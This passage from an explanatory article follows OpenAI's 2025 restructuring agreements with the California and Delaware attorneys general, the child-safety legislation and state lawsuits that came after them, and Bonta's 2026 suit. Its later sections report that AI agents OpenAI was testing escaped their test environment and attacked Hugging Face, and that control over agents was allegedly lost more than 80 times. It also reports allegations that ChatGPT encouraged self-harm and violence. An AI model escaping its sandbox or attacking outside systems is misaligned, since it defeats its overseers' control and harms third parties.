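EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, rejected the deal. It had wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, told CalMatters that the overlapping boards created "a bazillion conflicts of interest", which especially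 worried her because the nonprofit was supposed to watch for harms, including those to children. The transfer would have removed those conflicts, but the new charity could not have blocked any OpenAI release unless it had also received the nonprofit's control rights.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that under the agreements the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role", but that much depended on its members and how close they were to OpenAI. Adler wanted the committee to be more independent.

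Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI, and his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, accused the attorneys general of trying to "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" is unfair because the reviews had lasted more than a year, although OpenAI gave formal notice of the final transaction only about two weeks before Bonta's office signed.

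Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, still called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The nonprofit's board had tried something like this in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he was back within days and several of the directors who had opposed him left, so the episode mostly supports Weissman. Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had met no resistance, which is better evidence against Weissman's view.

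## What have lawmakers and attorneys general done about OpenAI since the agreements?

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children, and eight other states did the same that October. California and Delaware do not appear to be among them. Bonta sued the company in November 2026 over cyberattacks by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. California's efforts on children and chatbots went mostly through the legislature and a proposed ballot measure, and OpenAI was involved in both.

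### AB 1064, the ballot measures and SB 1119

On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the companion chatbot bill that Bonta had backed. He objected that its restrictions were broad enough to keep minors from using such chatbots at all. The same day he signed a milder bill, SB 243, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to software.

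The veto of AB 1064 came two weeks before Bonta's office signed the MOU, so he knew that the bill's detailed rules and penalties would not become law that year. He did not get them from OpenAI either. Perhaps OpenAI would have refused, or perhaps he thought such rules belonged in a statute that bound every company.

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then tried to bypass the governor. California lets campaigners put a proposed law to a popular vote if they collect enough signatures. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, filed an initiative in November to restore the protections lost in the veto, and OpenAI responded with a competing one. In January 2026 the two sides compromised on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which called for companies to estimate which users were under 18 and to undergo independent safety audits.

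Several advocacy groups signed an open letter against the compromise, claiming it would shield AI companies from liability and undermine age verification. Bonta and OpenAI had already disagreed over age verification in September 2025.

Common Sense Media met the critics in February. The sponsors then put the initiative on hold and turned to the legislature. To support that effort, OpenAI pledged $10 million to a new political action committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, and as of April OpenAI was the committee's only funder. Some of the child safety groups the committee approached for endorsements said they had not known how involved OpenAI was, and at least two withdrew when they found out.

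OpenAI (2026) included youth safety in the public policy agenda it published on 3 June, and in August it supported SB 1119, another California bill on children and chatbots. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want some legislation of this kind, because the MOU binds only OpenAI and a statute would require its competitors to protect teenagers too.

### The states' claims about ChatGPT and children

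On 10 December 2025, six weeks after the agreements, 42 attorneys general announced a letter to OpenAI and other AI companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. They demanded robust safety testing, clear warnings to consumers and product recall procedures, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). They wanted the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The quoted parts of Bonta and Jennings's September letter were much less specific.

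The attorneys general wrote that their support for innovation did not extend to using residents, "especially children, as guinea pigs". They listed five cases, including the two from the September letter, and three involved adults. Jennings signed but Bonta did not, although the MOU left him free to do so.

Florida signed as well, and on 1 June 2026 it sued five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit, and Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint runs to more than 80 pages and makes ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and breach of the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida is seeking damages, a court order against the practices and up to $10,000 per violation.

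On children, the Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT collects minors' data without meaningful parental oversight and causes behavioural addiction and cognitive harm. OpenAI had released its parental controls eight months earlier. The dispute is therefore partly about whether controls that a teenager must agree to, and can later undo, provide meaningful oversight. Florida also alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe when it encouraged self-harm and violence.

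Within two weeks, a coalition of attorneys general had begun a joint investigation. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that New York served a subpoena on 12 June for records on OpenAI's treatment of minors and older people, as well as on advertising, health data and how it keeps users engaged. OpenAI replied that it took the concerns "seriously" and would "engage constructively".

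OpenAI had just filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of $852 billion. This gave the states a little of the leverage that Bonta and Jennings had during the restructuring, because a company going public has to disclose its legal risks to investors.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

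Any state can bring a claim that a company misled customers who live there. Florida and the eight other states therefore did not need OpenAI to be a charity, or to be headquartered or incorporated in their territory. California and Delaware have those additional connections to OpenAI, yet they seem not to have brought such claims. Bonta filed a separate suit on another subject a month later, and Jennings's office was still demanding information from OpenAI in early November.

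Jennings did act on children and chatbots that autumn, but against Character Technologies, the bankrupt owner of Character.AI. State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) announced on 15 October that Delaware had joined other states in a filing in the bankruptcy case. The filing raised concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices and called for protections for children.

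### Bonta's subpoena and lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Similar incidents later came to light. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026), TheWrap's report of an interview with Bonta, said the attack did no serious damage. The attack still prompted more official activity around OpenAI than the September 2025 letter had.

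Alabama and other states wrote to OpenAI in August to demand an explanation. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken state law. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On the same day, he told a business conference that scrutiny of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic was "a top priority for our office". On 2 November, Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Jennings's department in Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena.

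California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards while telling the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He attributes this to a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

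According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications, and would not describe all the incidents it knew about.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but published no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Before the suit, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, according to a summary of the complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, the day after Bonta's subpoena.

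The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, under which a court can order a defendant to remove a danger to the community. Headwaters Wire reported that Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of gains and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The $2,500 is a tenth of the $25,000 maximum in AB 1064.

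Bonta does not appear to be relying on the MOU. The complaint's title page cites only the two consumer and nuisance statutes, its opening paragraphs mention neither the agreement nor children, and Headwaters Wire's list of the claims does not include a breach of the agreement. The press release, the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), likewise announced a suit "over Cybersecurity Incidents".

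Bonta could plausibly have used the MOU, since it obliges OpenAI to give his office timely information and he accuses the company of withholding it. But to prove that OpenAI broke the agreement's safety terms, he would need a judge to interpret phrases that nobody has yet interpreted. California courts, by contrast, have decades of experience with unfair competition claims, and the statute sets a penalty for each violation.

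Bonta is suing both the PBC and the nonprofit, a charity whose assets he is supposed to protect. Any penalty against the nonprofit would presumably come out of those assets. But the nonprofit controls the PBC, and its safety committee has the power to halt a model, so a court order that covered only the PBC would not cover the people who have the final say on safety.

### The agreements after a year

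Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before the MOU's deadline for appointing a second director from outside the PBC's board. He and Kolter are the only ones of the nonprofit's 11 directors who are not also on the PBC's board. The finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both boards in July.

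These figures come from the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that marked the deal's first anniversary by grading OpenAI on it. It was written by opponents of the board structure, who had told Bonta in May 2026 that the structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". The *Report Card* concedes that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI made it for publicity during the uproar over Hugging Face.

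Even if they are right about the motive, OpenAI did what it had promised. The MOU called for one more independent director, and the nonprofit chose someone whose career has been in AI safety. If nine out of 11 is too much overlap, the terms Bonta accepted are mainly to blame.

The *OpenAI Report Card* has a better argument about money. It cites documents disclosed in Musk's lawsuit showing that, about two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares. It also points out that Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. Directors with interests like these have to balance them against the mission and the PBC's shareholders, and the MOU's requirement of one extra director does little to address that conflict.

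The accusation on safety is that OpenAI dropped the word from its mission statement and then dismantled four safety teams. The timing is partly wrong, because OpenAI closed two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the MOU existed. The strongest example is the Preparedness team, which OpenAI allegedly dissolved just before the Hugging Face attack. The change to the mission statement does not directly affect the MOU's safety clauses, but it is awkward because Bonta and Jennings had based much of their September letter on safety being one of the charity's founding purposes.

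The MOU also requires the nonprofit to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. The authors suspect that the nonprofit has not done so, but they infer this from OpenAI's general record and do not show what staff and resources the committee has. Kolter's testimony about the delays his committee requested counts in OpenAI's favour. The company also disclosed several other incidents after the attack. It wrote to Newsom in support of stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits, under SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI. The authors reply that OpenAI's reforms remain voluntary.

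Other critics want Bonta to reopen the deal. The Economic Security Project asked him to assess whether the nonprofit's structure and its record of keeping its commitments protect its assets from conflicts of interest. Teri Olle, director of the group's California branch, said he needed to "revisit his agreement" before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and warned that not doing so would leave investors with an unresolved question. Bonta's November suit does not appear to do that, since it concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not who governs the company.

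There is no public sign that anyone has tested paragraph 12, in which OpenAI promised to keep mitigating risks "to teens and others". Bonta may have raised it in the private quarterly meetings that the MOU provides for. If the eight states prove that ChatGPT was unsafe for children, he could use that as evidence, but OpenAI could still answer that it never stopped taking measures. The Hugging Face attack might have been a better test, because paragraph 12 covers the development of AI as well as its release, and the company that the agents attacked easily counts as one of the "others".
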